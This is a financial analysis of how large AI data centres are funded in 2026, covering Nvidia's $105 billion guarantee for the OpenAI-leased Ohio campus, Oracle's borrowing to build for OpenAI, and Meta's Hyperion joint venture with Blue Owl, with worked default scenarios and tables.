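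Firmus has already needed more help. In October it cancelled a stock market listing that would have raised up to $5.5 billion, because global investors showed too little interest (Dina 2026, *Huang*). One Australian pension fund that did not invest liked the business but thought the price was too high. Nvidia, already a shareholder, was then discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars more. Compute rents were still rising at the time.

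## The Ohio data centre leased to OpenAI and guaranteed by Nvidia

In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion to support a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease and that will not start running until 2028. The most Nvidia could pay for this one customer is about four times the roughly $26 billion that its revenue floor for Sharon AI and Firmus might cost over six years if nobody else wanted their GPUs.

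### Who builds, who rents and who guarantees

The campus, called PORTS-Pike, is in Pike County, partly on the site of a Cold War uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy, a SoftBank company that develops power plants and data centres, will build, own and operate it. Nvidia and its partners announced that OpenAI will lease it for 20 years (Nvidia, 2026). The full plan is for 8 gigawatts of computing equipment.

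Nvidia's guarantees cover the first 4.25 gigawatts, more than twice the data centre power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. SB Energy is due to finish this part in nine phases between 2028 and 2030. Nvidia has an option to support the remaining 3.75 gigawatts.

The first 800 megawatts will run largely on the existing infrastructure of AEP, the local electricity company, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). Capacity beyond that needs new power plants and transmission lines. SoftBank and SB Energy plan at least 10 gigawatts of generation, at least 9.2 of them fuelled by natural gas.

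Nvidia told investors that a gigawatt of this infrastructure costs $50–60 billion, of which it estimates roughly $35–47 billion would be its own revenue. Its guarantee covers only the land, power and shell, not the chips.

SB Energy still had to raise the money when the companies signed. Rooprai and Bautzer (2026), in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, reported that SB Energy would combine equity, perhaps from a stock market listing, with project loans and possibly bonds. The lenders would depend on rent from OpenAI, which makes losses and has no investment-grade credit rating. Nvidia's guarantee is meant to reassure them.

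### Who pays if OpenAI stops

Nvidia's promise is a residual value guarantee, a commitment that an asset will be worth at least a set amount if the tenant leaves. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* (2026) compares it to a car lease. Nvidia described the sequence in a filing on 17 August:

1. OpenAI pays rent once a phase is ready for use. Nvidia's guarantee for that phase starts at the same time, so until then SB Energy and its lenders bear the cost of delays.
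2. OpenAI misses payments, or becomes insolvent and defaults on the lease.
3. Nvidia chooses a remedy. It can take over the lease, have SB Energy look for a new tenant, start a sale, let the lease end, or wait for up to a year while paying certain project costs.
4. Nvidia pays SB Energy the difference between the lease's guaranteed minimum value and whatever a new lease or a sale brings in. Its payments for all nine phases together cannot exceed $105 billion.
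5. OpenAI owes Nvidia everything Nvidia has paid.

Suppose OpenAI defaults on one phase when it still owes $12 billion, and the guaranteed minimum value is $10 billion. SB Energy finds a new tenant whose lease is worth $7 billion. Nvidia pays $3 billion, SB Energy loses $2 billion, and OpenAI owes Nvidia $3 billion. If the new lease were worth $10 billion or more, Nvidia would pay nothing.

State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) argues that the last step, OpenAI's promise to pay, is nearly worthless because OpenAI would owe the money only after it had proved unable to pay. That is right if OpenAI is insolvent. But if OpenAI were solvent and stopped paying because it no longer wanted the building, the promise would have real value, because OpenAI would still have to bear the cost.

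The guarantee for each phase ends after 20 years, or earlier if OpenAI ends the lease under its terms or earns a satisfactory credit rating. The rating condition puts some risk back on the lenders, because Nvidia would owe nothing if OpenAI earned the rating in 2031 and failed in 2035.

### How the exposure falls over time

Nvidia (2026) said in its report for the quarter to July that its exposure would grow as SB Energy completed each phase, then shrink over that phase's lease. It did not give the yearly amounts in its August filing. The table assumes that the nine phases have equal guaranteed values totalling $105 billion, that three phases start each January from 2028 to 2030, and that each value falls by a twentieth of its starting amount every year. The last two columns show what Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI defaulted on everything on each date.

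| January | Guaranteed value in force | Nvidia pays if 90% is recovered | Nvidia pays if 30% is recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $4 billion | $25 billion |
| 2030 | $100 billion | $10 billion | $70 billion |
| 2035 | $74 billion | $7 billion | $51 billion |
| 2040 | $47 billion | $5 billion | $33 billion |
| 2045 | $21 billion | $2 billion | $15 billion |
| 2050 | none | none | none |

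The real decline is probably slower at first. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* reports that the contract's calculations use a discount rate and the landlord's rate of return, which suggests the amount falls more like a mortgage balance, where early payments are mostly interest. A 20-year loan at 6% with equal payments still has 85% outstanding after five years and 64% after ten, compared with 75% and 50% in the example.

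### From $250 billion to $105 billion

In late July, the press reported that Nvidia was considering a guarantee of about $250 billion for the whole 10-gigawatt campus and, separately, ways to finance $350 billion of chips for OpenAI (Constantin 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% on the morning of the reports, and the price of insuring its bonds against default through credit default swaps rose. By 14 August the reported guarantee had fallen below $120 billion, and three days later the companies signed a guarantee of $105 billion.

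Most of the reduction came from covering a smaller part of the campus. The 10 gigawatts probably referred to power generation, which supports about 8 gigawatts of computing equipment. On that basis, the July proposal came to $31 billion per gigawatt of equipment and the final August cap to $25 billion. At the July rate, covering only 4.25 gigawatts would have meant a guarantee of about $133 billion, so leaving out the later stages accounts for roughly four-fifths of the $145 billion reduction. If Nvidia used its option on those stages at the August rate, the total would rise to nearly $200 billion.

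The Next Web considers the change in terms more important than the lower figure, because Nvidia now guarantees what the site is worth instead of what OpenAI owes. The contract makes this distinction less clear, because the minimum value it guarantees includes power and transmission costs as well as the data centre. Those added costs may explain why the cap is so high. If a gigawatt of capacity costs $50–60 billion and Nvidia's products account for $35–47 billion of that, the rest costs around $15 billion, well below the $25 billion cap.

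The August deal did not include financing for the chips. A week earlier, Nvidia had signed preliminary agreements with six financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, aimed at raising more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI compute. The investment platform INDmoney cites a Barron's report that Nvidia might guarantee residual value of up to 25% of an individual transaction, case by case.

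Such a guarantee would be riskier per dollar than the one in Ohio, because chips lose value much faster than buildings and power lines. Suppose Nvidia promised that a $100 million cluster would still be worth $25 million after six years. If its value fell 20% a year, the cluster would be worth $26 million and Nvidia would pay nothing. If it fell 25% a year, the cluster would be worth $18 million and Nvidia would owe $7 million. Estimates of the actual rate range from about 20% to 30% a year. Nvidia can influence the outcome by how quickly it releases new chips.

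### What Nvidia gets in return

Nvidia argues in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that AI labs need more compute than they can finance on their own credit records. Hyperscalers can secure sites on their own credit, and Nvidia expects most of its customers to keep doing so. It presents the Ohio guarantee as an extension of its advance orders to suppliers, this time to secure scarce land and power.

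Nvidia guaranteed the lease on the condition that the site host only Nvidia AI equipment, with limited exceptions that it has not described. OpenAI has alternatives to Nvidia's chips. It has designed its own, and AMD has offered it warrants for up to 10% of AMD's shares in exchange for very large orders. Google took shares in return for guaranteeing Fluidstack's rent, while Nvidia is mainly getting 20 years of control over which AI equipment the site uses.

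Nvidia estimates that each generation of equipment at the site would use about 1.5 million GPUs and bring Nvidia $150–200 billion in revenue. At the gross margin it forecasts for next year, its gross profit on the first generation would be $108–146 billion, more than its maximum payment under the guarantee. OpenAI needs the chips to use the building, so Nvidia would probably have made that profit before any default, unless it had also lent OpenAI the money to buy them.

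As with the revenue floor, Nvidia could earn the same profit from another customer while chips are scarce. But its shortage forecast extends only to January 2028, about when the first phase opens. The guarantee helps secure a buyer for later years, when Nvidia may need one.

Nvidia also cites an opportunity to sell OpenAI roughly $600 billion of compute by 2030, though these are not firm orders. INDmoney scaled up Nvidia's revenue estimate for Ohio and found that the 12 gigawatts OpenAI has committed to or planned would bring in $424–565 billion. Reaching $600 billion would probably take the full 16 gigawatts, and that assumes Nvidia extends its support to the rest of the campus.

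### Is the financing circular?

Critics call a deal circular financing when a supplier helps fund its own customer, so that some of the supplier's sales depend on its own money or credit. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) describes deals in which "everything's fine unless one of us has a problem", because then both companies do. Nvidia supplies the chips for PORTS-Pike, guarantees the tenant's lease and is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, the landlord. It has also invested $30 billion in OpenAI, according to the essay *The Chipmaker Turned Guarantor*.

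Nvidia's answer is "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." The contract does require OpenAI to pay, and suppliers of aircraft and cars often help customers pay for equipment. It is less clear whether OpenAI can afford the lease and the equipment. If the $105 billion were a 20-year loan at 6%, the payments would be about $9 billion a year. Buying $150–200 billion of Nvidia equipment every five years would add $30–40 billion a year. Together, these would roughly equal OpenAI's entire revenue, which was running at just over $40 billion a year in August, and OpenAI has other data centres to pay for.

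OpenAI's revenue had doubled in a year, so these costs may look much smaller relative to revenue by 2030. But *The Chipmaker Turned Guarantor* cites projections that OpenAI will lose $74 billion in 2028, the year the first lease starts. Investors would then still be paying for part of its compute. Nvidia's $30 billion would cover at most a fifth of the cost of one generation of equipment.

The deal is more circular in its credit than in its cash flows. State of AI points out that the dispute is about whose credit makes the project financeable, and that nobody doubted whose name was on the lease. SB Energy's lenders are relying on Nvidia, whose ability to pay depends on demand for the same chips.

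Nvidia also replies that the site could be leased to someone else, because so many companies use its chips. Anthropic quickly took SpaceX's idle GPUs in Memphis in 2026, which supports this for times of shortage. The nine phases in Ohio average less than 500 megawatts each, so SB Energy could also divide the campus among several tenants.

How much Nvidia would owe depends heavily on why OpenAI failed. If OpenAI had lost its customers to Anthropic and Google, those companies would need more compute, and the site might recover about 90% of its guaranteed value. In the example above, Nvidia would owe about $10 billion in 2030. If demand for AI had slumped generally, the site might recover only 30%, and Nvidia might owe $70 billion. Nvidia's own sales would be falling too, and its OpenAI shares might be worth very little. INDmoney calls this "wrong-way risk". Both percentages are guesses, because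 no campus of this size has ever come up for reletting.

The exclusivity condition could also make a new tenant harder to find. Google and Amazon are among the few companies able to rent several gigawatts, and they increasingly use their own chips. Nvidia could presumably waive the condition to reduce its losses, but it would then be paying to make room for a competitor's chips.

Nvidia's guarantee is only partly comparable to arrangements from earlier crises. *The Chipmaker Turned Guarantor* compares Nvidia with Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that had $8.1 billion of customer financing on the eve of the telecom crash and disclosed it only in footnotes. Nvidia published the guarantee's cap and triggers on the day it signed. The essay also notes that the insurer AIG had to hand over cash as soon as its credit rating fell in 2008, while Nvidia's agreement has no such requirement.

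It is unclear how much capacity the guarantee adds. By February, SoftBank and SB Energy had planned 10 gigawatts of power for the site, according to a US government fact sheet quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026). Another large tenant might have wanted a site with that much power, but few could have signed for 4.25 gigawatts on their own credit. Nvidia's guarantee probably brought some of the construction forward. It also helped OpenAI get the site and kept most rival chips out. Smaller users will get none of this compute unless OpenAI sublets it.

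### Nvidia's guarantees reach $118 billion

| Date | Most Nvidia could have to pay under its guarantees |
| --- | --- |
| October 2025 | $0.9 billion |
| January 2026 | $3.5 billion |
| August 2026 | $108.5 billion |
| October 2026 | $118 billion |

Nvidia reported the latest figure in November and had paid nothing on its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Up to $105 billion of the guarantees is for the Ohio campus, and Nvidia's obligations grow only as developers complete the projects. Its other guarantees had almost quadrupled since the summer, from $3.5 billion to $13 billion. In July, Nvidia also had $20 billion of data centre leases that it had signed as the tenant and expected to pass on to other companies. These leases protect Nvidia less than a guarantee does, because it owes the rent unless it finds another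 company to take over.

Credit analysts mostly accept that Nvidia can pay, but Vested's *Does Nvidia actually have $200 billion of debt?* reports that analysts could not estimate its exposure from what it had disclosed, and that rating agencies leaned towards treating the exposure as debt. More generally, Morgan Stanley's analysts said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to assess how much large technology companies might owe, according to Semafor's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion backstop for OpenAI data center* (2026).

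KBRA counts about $3.2 trillion of commitments and conditional support at seven large companies, including Nvidia. It recommends analysing guarantees separately from fixed debts, because guarantees may never cost anything. Six of the seven companies still have little debt by conventional measures.

If rating agencies counted the whole $118 billion as debt, Nvidia's debt would total about $151 billion, including the $33 billion of bonds it had in July. S&P, which raised Nvidia's rating in June, forecast free cash flow of $196 billion for the year to January 2027, according to Asianet Newsable. About nine months of that cash flow would cover the debt, but S&P made the forecast before the Ohio deal and for a year of very strong demand.

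## Oracle's data centres for OpenAI: borrowing against an AI lab's promise

Meta's good credit supported CoreWeave's borrowing. OpenAI has no investment-grade rating, so for its data centres Oracle borrowed the money, leased the buildings and bought the chips in Oracle's own name. Dubitsky (2026) writes in *AI Patient Zero*, a critical study of Oracle's finances, that OpenAI is "essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating". By then, S&P rated Oracle one notch above junk.

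### The contract and the sites

On 30 June 2025 Oracle told investors that it had signed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 financial year, which begins in June 2027. It did not name the customer. The press has since put Oracle's contract with OpenAI at $300 billion over five years (Scott 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*). Cape Fear Advisors, in *Oracle, Adding It Up*, searched Oracle's filings and both companies' public statements and did not find the $300 billion figure in any of them. The reported total averages $60 billion a year, about twice the figure Oracle filed, so either the payments start low and rise or the total includes later agreements.

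Oracle's backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, rose from $138 billion to $455 billion in the three months to August 2025. GuruFocus attributes the whole increase to OpenAI, but Oracle attributed it to four contracts with three customers. If OpenAI accounted for $300 billion, that was about two-thirds of the backlog. By August 2026, new commitments from Meta, Nvidia and others had helped raise the backlog to $664 billion, and OpenAI's share had fallen to about 45%. S&P put it at around half in July.

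Oracle depends on OpenAI for much of its growth. Chalfin and Pugh (2025), in *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting*, report that Oracle aimed for revenue of $225 billion in its 2030 financial year, up from $67 billion in 2026, largely because of the OpenAI contract. S&P expects OpenAI to provide more than a third of Oracle's revenue by 2028.

The largest site in use is at Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model. On 20 November 2026, Oracle described the site as "nearly complete". At Shackelford, also in Texas, Oracle had all its permits and expected the first Vera Rubin machines within weeks. Other sites are planned in New Mexico and Wisconsin. Dubitsky counts one of the five main campuses as operating, with about 8% of the planned capacity.

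OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced the Stargate joint venture in January 2025 and said they would spend $100 billion almost immediately. By February 2026 it had stalled and had no staff, according to The Information, and OpenAI was looking for compute elsewhere. But Oracle's own building sped up. Oracle (2026) reported that it delivered 850 megawatts and more than 300,000 GPUs to its AI customers, including OpenAI, between June and early September 2026. That was almost three times what it had delivered in the previous quarter.

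### Oracle pays first

Oracle leases many of its buildings from developers, who borrow against its promise to pay rent. Oracle orders and installs the chips, then charges OpenAI as each block of capacity opens, so Oracle pays for any delay before then.

Suppose Oracle rents a 1-gigawatt site for $1.9 billion a year, about the rate Fluidstack agreed to pay TeraWulf, to hold $40 billion of chips with a useful life of five years. If the chips arrive three months late, Oracle pays nearly $500 million in rent for an empty building. If the chips arrive on time but the electricity is three months late, the chips lose about $2 billion in value before they earn anything, and Oracle also pays interest on them.

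Oracle's leases also run much longer than its customer contracts, according to Dubitsky, and Oracle's *Annual Report* (2026) warns that the leases "typically do not align with the duration and pricing of customer contracts". With a 15-year lease on the example site, Oracle would still owe $19 billion of rent if OpenAI left after five years.

By then the chips would have little value, but OpenAI would have paid for most of their useful life. Oracle would still have the building and power connection, which are easier to lease again. The chips' short life is a bigger danger to Oracle if OpenAI stops paying in the second or third year.

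Oracle carries less of this risk on some newer contracts, because customers either pay for the GPUs in advance or buy the GPUs themselves and have Oracle run them. These arrangements covered $75 billion of hardware by June, according to Oracle's full-year results (Oracle, 2026). A customer that brings its own chips bears the loss as they age. Most of these arrangements came with contracts signed in the first half of 2026, so the 2025 OpenAI contract probably still relies mainly on Oracle's money.

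### Oracle's debt, cash and credit ratings

| Date | Backlog | Free cash flow, previous 12 months | Borrowings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | $138 billion | –$0.4 billion | $92.6 billion |
| August 2025 | $455 billion | –$5.9 billion | not given |
| February 2026 | $553 billion | –$24.7 billion | not given |
| May 2026 | $638 billion | –$23.7 billion | $129.5 billion |

The February cash figure comes from Gerut (2026), *Oracle blows investors away with 22% ‘hyper growth’*. Over the year to May 2026, Oracle's business produced $32 billion of cash, and the company spent $56 billion on data centres and equipment. It raised $43 billion by selling bonds. In February it paid 4.95% on five-year notes, about half the rate CoreWeave paid on its unsecured notes two months later. But the rate on Oracle's 30-year notes rose from 5.95% in September 2025 to 6.70% in February 2026, perhaps partly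 because rates in general had risen.

Free cash flow looked better in the quarter to August 2026, at –$5 billion, but by Dubitsky's count customers' advance payments made up nearly half of the $23 billion of operating cash flow. Without them, free cash flow would have been about –$16 billion. The advances reduce what Oracle has to borrow, but Oracle still has to deliver the compute.

S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, its lowest investment-grade rating, on 9 July 2026. It cited Oracle's growing need for capital, its uncertain path to profit, rapid change in the industry and its dependence on a few customers, according to Caixin's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026). S&P admitted that it had underestimated the investment required. It now expected free cash flow of about –$42 billion in the year to May 2027, nearly double the deficit it had forecast earlier, according to Quirke's *Oracle Is One Step From Junk*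 (2026). Microsoft was rated AAA, Google's parent Alphabet AA+ and Amazon AA. In November, Moody's kept Oracle at Baa2, one notch higher than S&P's rating, with a negative outlook, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026).

Some critics think even BBB- is generous. Koharki (2026) argues in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* that giving a company time to prove its business model is reasonable only if the numbers make sense. Dubitsky calculates, by his own method, that Oracle's debts are 9.3 times its earnings, and thinks an investment-grade rating requires no more than 3 times. He mocks S&P for relying on Oracle's "commitment to investment grade". But Oracle has backed that commitment by selling $20 billion of new shares over the summer and more in November, which protects lenders at the expense of existing shareholders.

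The price of insuring Oracle's debt suggests investors are worried. Insuring $10 million of it cost about $300,000 a year on 12 November 2026, up from less than $60,000 a year earlier. If insurers lost 60 cents on the dollar in a default, the November price would cover a default risk of at most 5% a year, up from 1%.

On 20 November Oracle said that it had all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract and would not depend on further talks with suppliers. It added that any media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong", but did not identify any. Oracle posted the statement a minute after the stock market closed, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026).

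Oracle's earlier statements about its funding are a reason for some caution. In the spring it said it did not expect to sell more bonds in 2026 beyond a plan it had already announced, and in June it repeated that it expected no more debt that year. In November it arranged a $20 billion sale of bonds and shares, including $10 billion of notes. With the shares sold over the summer, this matched the $40 billion it had planned to raise in the year to May 2027, so Oracle borrowed sooner than it had said but apparently not more. Its funding plan, which EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) dates to an investor day on 28 October, also relies on suppliers letting it pay later.

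Oracle expects positive free cash flow from about December 2027 and more than $30 billion of it in the year to May 2029, a forecast that depends on OpenAI paying.

### A year in which OpenAI pays 70%

Oracle does not publish the costs of the contract, so the costs in this example are invented. OpenAI has promised Oracle $60 billion for the year, the annual average of the reported contract. Oracle must pay $36 billion that year on the loans it took out for the chips, which it is repaying with interest over five years. It also owes its landlords $8 billion and spends $4 billion on electricity and staff. If OpenAI pays in full, Oracle keeps $12 billion.

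Instead, OpenAI pays $42 billion and gives back the 30% of the machines it cannot pay for.

| What happens to the returned machines | Oracle's income | Left after $48 billion of costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They stay empty | $42.0 billion | –$6.0 billion |
| New customers pay 40% less | $52.8 billion | $4.8 billion |
| New customers pay 20% more | $63.6 billion | $15.6 billion |

If the machines stay empty, Oracle bears the whole $18 billion shortfall. It loses its $12 billion profit and has to find another $6 billion, about what it paid in dividends in its last financial year. Oracle's older business could probably cover that for a while, since software support alone brings in nearly $20 billion a year. Oracle would still owe its landlords, lenders and chip suppliers in full, because its promises to them do not depend on OpenAI.

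If S&P cut Oracle to junk, the price of its bonds would probably fall, and anyone who had to sell would take a loss. Lenders to Oracle's landlords face the same problem. An $18 billion loan for its New Mexico data centre was trading at 90 cents on the dollar by November, before the site had opened. After a downgrade, suppliers that had agreed to wait for payment would worry about getting it and would probably lose future orders.

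Oracle's size would not protect the others from a much larger default. If OpenAI paid only 25% and nobody else wanted the machines, Oracle would be $33 billion short in this example, more than the cash its business produced in the year to May 2026. Oracle would then have to sell more shares, renegotiate its leases or stop paying some of its debts. Most of its bonds come due after May 2031, which would give it time, but it would still owe the money after the chips had stopped bringing in revenue.

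Dubitsky's own estimate is larger because it covers all of Oracle's customers over several years. He calculates a shortfall of $172 billion if they pay 75% of what they promised, and $514 billion if they pay 25%. These shortfalls are about a quarter and three-quarters of $686 billion, which is slightly more than Oracle's entire backlog, so they seem to leave out any income from new tenants. They are better read as an upper limit on the losses than as a forecast.

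### Can OpenAI pay?

In August, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $40 billion a year, less than the $60 billion it would owe Oracle in an average year. If revenue doubled in each of the next two years, it would reach $160 billion, and the Oracle bill would take 38% of it. If revenue grew 50% a year instead, it would reach $90 billion, and the bill would take two-thirds. In either case, OpenAI would still have to pay its other cloud suppliers, its staff and the rent in Ohio.

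OpenAI will therefore probably need investors' money for some years even if it keeps growing fast. In February, The Information reported that OpenAI had raised its revenue forecasts but also predicted $111 billion more cash burn through 2030. In November it reportedly sought at least $30 billion from investors but closed a round of $11 billion, which would cover its average bill from Oracle for about two months. The round valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, so selling 5% of the company at that price would pay for a year of Oracle's compute, but the small round suggests that buyers may be hard to find.

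### Could Oracle let the machines to someone else?

Oracle's best argument is that AI compute is scarce. Customers were using 97.9% of its GPUs in the quarter to August, and Oracle renewed or resold GPU capacity at prices 20% higher than in the previous contracts, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*. ERP Today's *Oracle’s Q4 2026 Earnings Call* reports that four customers each signed for more than $8 billion in the quarter to May. If OpenAI had given back a few hundred megawatts in 2026, Oracle could very likely have rented them out at a profit, as in the last row of the table.

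Finding another customer for several gigawatts would be harder. Sam Altman reportedly told Samsung executives in October that only OpenAI and Anthropic were driving major growth in demand. Altman had a reason to make OpenAI look indispensable to a memory supplier. But if he was roughly right, Anthropic would be the only obvious replacement, and it already has about $900 billion of commitments.

New tenants could also choose older machines. Matsuoka estimates that a GB300 bought in 2026, at peak memory prices, costs 3.2 times as much per unit of data moved through its memory as an H100 that is already paid off. The H100's owner can therefore charge rents at which Oracle would lose money. Oracle's position should improve with the chips it buys in 2027, which Matsuoka considers the safest year to buy. The Stargate machines due in 2028 and 2029 are at risk if cheap models pull down the prices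 that labs like OpenAI can charge.

Events in 2026 supported Oracle on demand but its critics on finance. Oracle filled its machines, won other large customers and got Abilene working well enough for OpenAI to train a leading model there. But its credit rating fell, its debt became much more expensive to insure, it had to sell billions of dollars of new shares, and its main customer raised about a third of the money it wanted. Oracle could probably survive a partial default by OpenAI while compute is scarce, but a general fall in demand for AI would be much more dangerous. The larger payments are due to start only in June 2027, so this was not tested in 2026.

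Oracle is less able than Meta to absorb losses because it has committed far more money than its software business earns. Its shareholders have already borne some of the risk. In July, Quirke reported that the share price was nearly 50% lower than a year earlier.

Other compute users have gained little so far. With 97.9% of Oracle's GPUs in use, there was almost nothing left to rent, and Oracle's customers paid the 20% price increase that helps its case. The contract probably got some sites built sooner, but smaller firms would get cheap access to them mainly if OpenAI failed to pay.

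## Meta's Hyperion data centre: passing risk to outside investors

Oracle borrowed in its own name to build for OpenAI. Meta has better credit than Oracle, yet in October 2025 it transferred an 80% stake in a data centre it was already building to outside investors and agreed to rent the site from them. The investors raised about $27 billion of debt for the site. Meta kept that debt off its balance sheet and has the right to stop renting after four years.

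### How the venture works

Hyperion is a campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm, would own 80% of a joint venture to develop it, and Meta would own 20%. The partners agreed to pay in those proportions for buildings, power equipment, cooling and network connections, which would cost about $27 billion, excluding servers. Meta contributed the land and the construction already under way, Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. Meta still manages the construction.

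Blue Owl's funds borrowed most of their share by selling bonds to the bond manager PIMCO and a few other investors. Notes on the website invest24, which appear to draw on press reports, list over $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity. Together, these sums exceed 80% of the building costs, probably because the investors also have to cover years of interest before they receive any rent.

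The leases start in 2029. Each runs for four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total, according to Meta's filing for the quarter to March (Meta, 2026). The rent for the first four years is $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year.

Four years of rent would repay less than half the debt, so Meta added a residual value guarantee. It resembles the one Nvidia later gave in Ohio, except that Meta is guaranteeing buildings it will use itself. If Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it in the first 16 years, and certain other conditions are met, it pays the venture any shortfall between the property's value at that time and an agreed minimum. The minimums start at about $28 billion in total and fall over time. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

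In July 2026, Meta (2026) announced a second venture on almost the same terms for a 1-gigawatt site in El Paso, Texas.

| | Hyperion, Louisiana | El Paso, Texas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner of the other 80% | Funds managed by Blue Owl | Funds managed by BlackRock |
| Development cost | about $27 billion | about $14 billion |
| Debt | over $27 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Meta's guarantee at the start | about $28 billion | about $13 billion |
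| First capacity or lease | 2029 | 2028 |

In both deals the guarantee starts slightly above the debt, which suggests the partners sized it to repay the lenders. That month Meta also raised its investment in the Hyperion campus to more than $50 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*).

Other hyperscalers also rely on other companies to borrow for data centres. Oracle's landlords borrow against its rent, and Google's guarantees helped bitcoin miners borrow to build for Fluidstack. Those leases run for ten years or more, whereas Meta can end its lease after four years if it pays for the data centre's loss in value.

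The outside money probably did not get either site started. Meta had begun building Hyperion before Blue Owl joined, and more than 2,300 people were already working at the El Paso site when BlackRock joined. The ventures freed cash that Meta could spend on servers or other sites, so they may have added some capacity elsewhere. Smaller users get no space at either campus while Meta occupies both in full.

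### Why the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet

A company normally has to include another company's debts in its accounts if it controls that company. Under American accounting rules, control of a venture like Hyperion depends on who has power over the decisions that matter most to its finances. Meta argues that these are the decisions about finding new tenants and selling buildings, and that it has no power over them, although running the construction and managing the property seems to give it control. It therefore records only its own stake, which was worth $2.37 billion in March 2026.

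This argument is a little strange, because the venture would need new tenants only if Meta left, and Meta's guarantee would then cover most of the loss. Meta's auditor, EY, listed the arrangement as a key audit matter in the company's 2025 accounts, according to gmt8press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026). Auditors use that label for unusually difficult judgements, so it doesn't mean EY found a mistake.

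Meta also doesn't record the rent on its balance sheet until the leases start. After that, it has to include rent for the renewal years only if it is reasonably certain to renew. It records nothing for the guarantee because it considers a payment unlikely.

Meta discloses in the notes to its accounts that the most it could lose on Hyperion is $45.99 billion. That total includes its stake, the money it still has to invest, the first four years of rent and the whole guarantee. It is 1.7 times what the site costs to develop.

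Hyperion is a small part of what Meta has promised. In March 2026, Meta had $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet started and $237.67 billion of other contracts it could not cancel, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). Together they were about seven times its $58.75 billion of bonds. Meta had also promised to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years if the provider could not sell it to others, much as Nvidia promised CoreWeave.

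### If Meta leaves in 2033

Suppose all the Hyperion leases start in January 2029 and Meta leaves the whole campus four years later. By then the site, which cost $27 billion, has lost 40% of its value and is worth $16.2 billion. Meta has not published how quickly its guarantee falls, so this example assumes the guarantee has dropped from $28 billion to $25 billion. It also assumes the $27 billion of debt carries 6.5% interest, the venture repays it in equal yearly payments from 2029 to 2049, and lenders are repaid first.

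By 2033 Meta has paid $12.3 billion in rent. About $9.8 billion of that went to the lenders, who are still owed $23.9 billion. Meta now pays $8.8 billion under its guarantee, and the venture sells the site for $16.2 billion. The combined $25 billion repays the lenders in full and leaves $1.1 billion for the owners.

| Value of the site in 2033 | Meta pays under the guarantee | Lenders receive | Left for the owners |
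| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $27.0 billion (no loss) | nothing | $23.9 billion | $3.1 billion |
| $21.6 billion (20% lower) | $3.4 billion | $23.9 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $16.2 billion (40% lower) | $8.8 billion | $23.9 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $8.1 billion (70% lower) | $16.9 billion | $23.9 billion | $1.1 billion |

If Meta had owned the whole site, the 40% fall would have cost it $10.8 billion. The venture therefore moves at most about $2 billion of that loss to outsiders, and Meta bears some of that $2 billion through its own 20% stake.

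The guarantee also gives Meta a reason to stay. If rents for similar buildings had fallen 40% too, Meta could save about $4.9 billion over the next four years by moving, but it would have to pay $8.8 billion to leave. It would probably leave only if it had little use for the space. Meta could also give up some buildings and keep others, because each has its own lease and guaranteed value.

The lenders are protected for almost the whole life of the bonds. If Hyperion's renewal options last four years each, as El Paso's seem to, Meta makes its last renewal decision after 16 years. It then either leaves, with the guarantee still in force, or renews and owes another four years of rent, which would be about $12 billion at the initial rate. The remaining debt in this example would be $8.4 billion. For lenders, this is close to a 20-year promise from Meta, although Meta will probably account for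 it as a four-year lease.

Lenders bear some risk. Meta owes nothing if the guarantee's conditions are not met, and it has not publicly described all of them. The guarantee also depends on the site's estimated value, which may be higher than what a buyer will pay. If valuers put the site at $16.2 billion and it sold for only $12 billion, the lenders in the example would be $3.1 billion short. Lenders also depend on Meta still being able to pay.

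### Do hyperscalers still have money to spare?

The value of Meta's promise depends on its finances, which have changed quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, its business produced $32.8 billion of cash and it spent $34.9 billion on capital projects. Free cash flow was –$2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Amazon's and Google's free cash flow was also negative.

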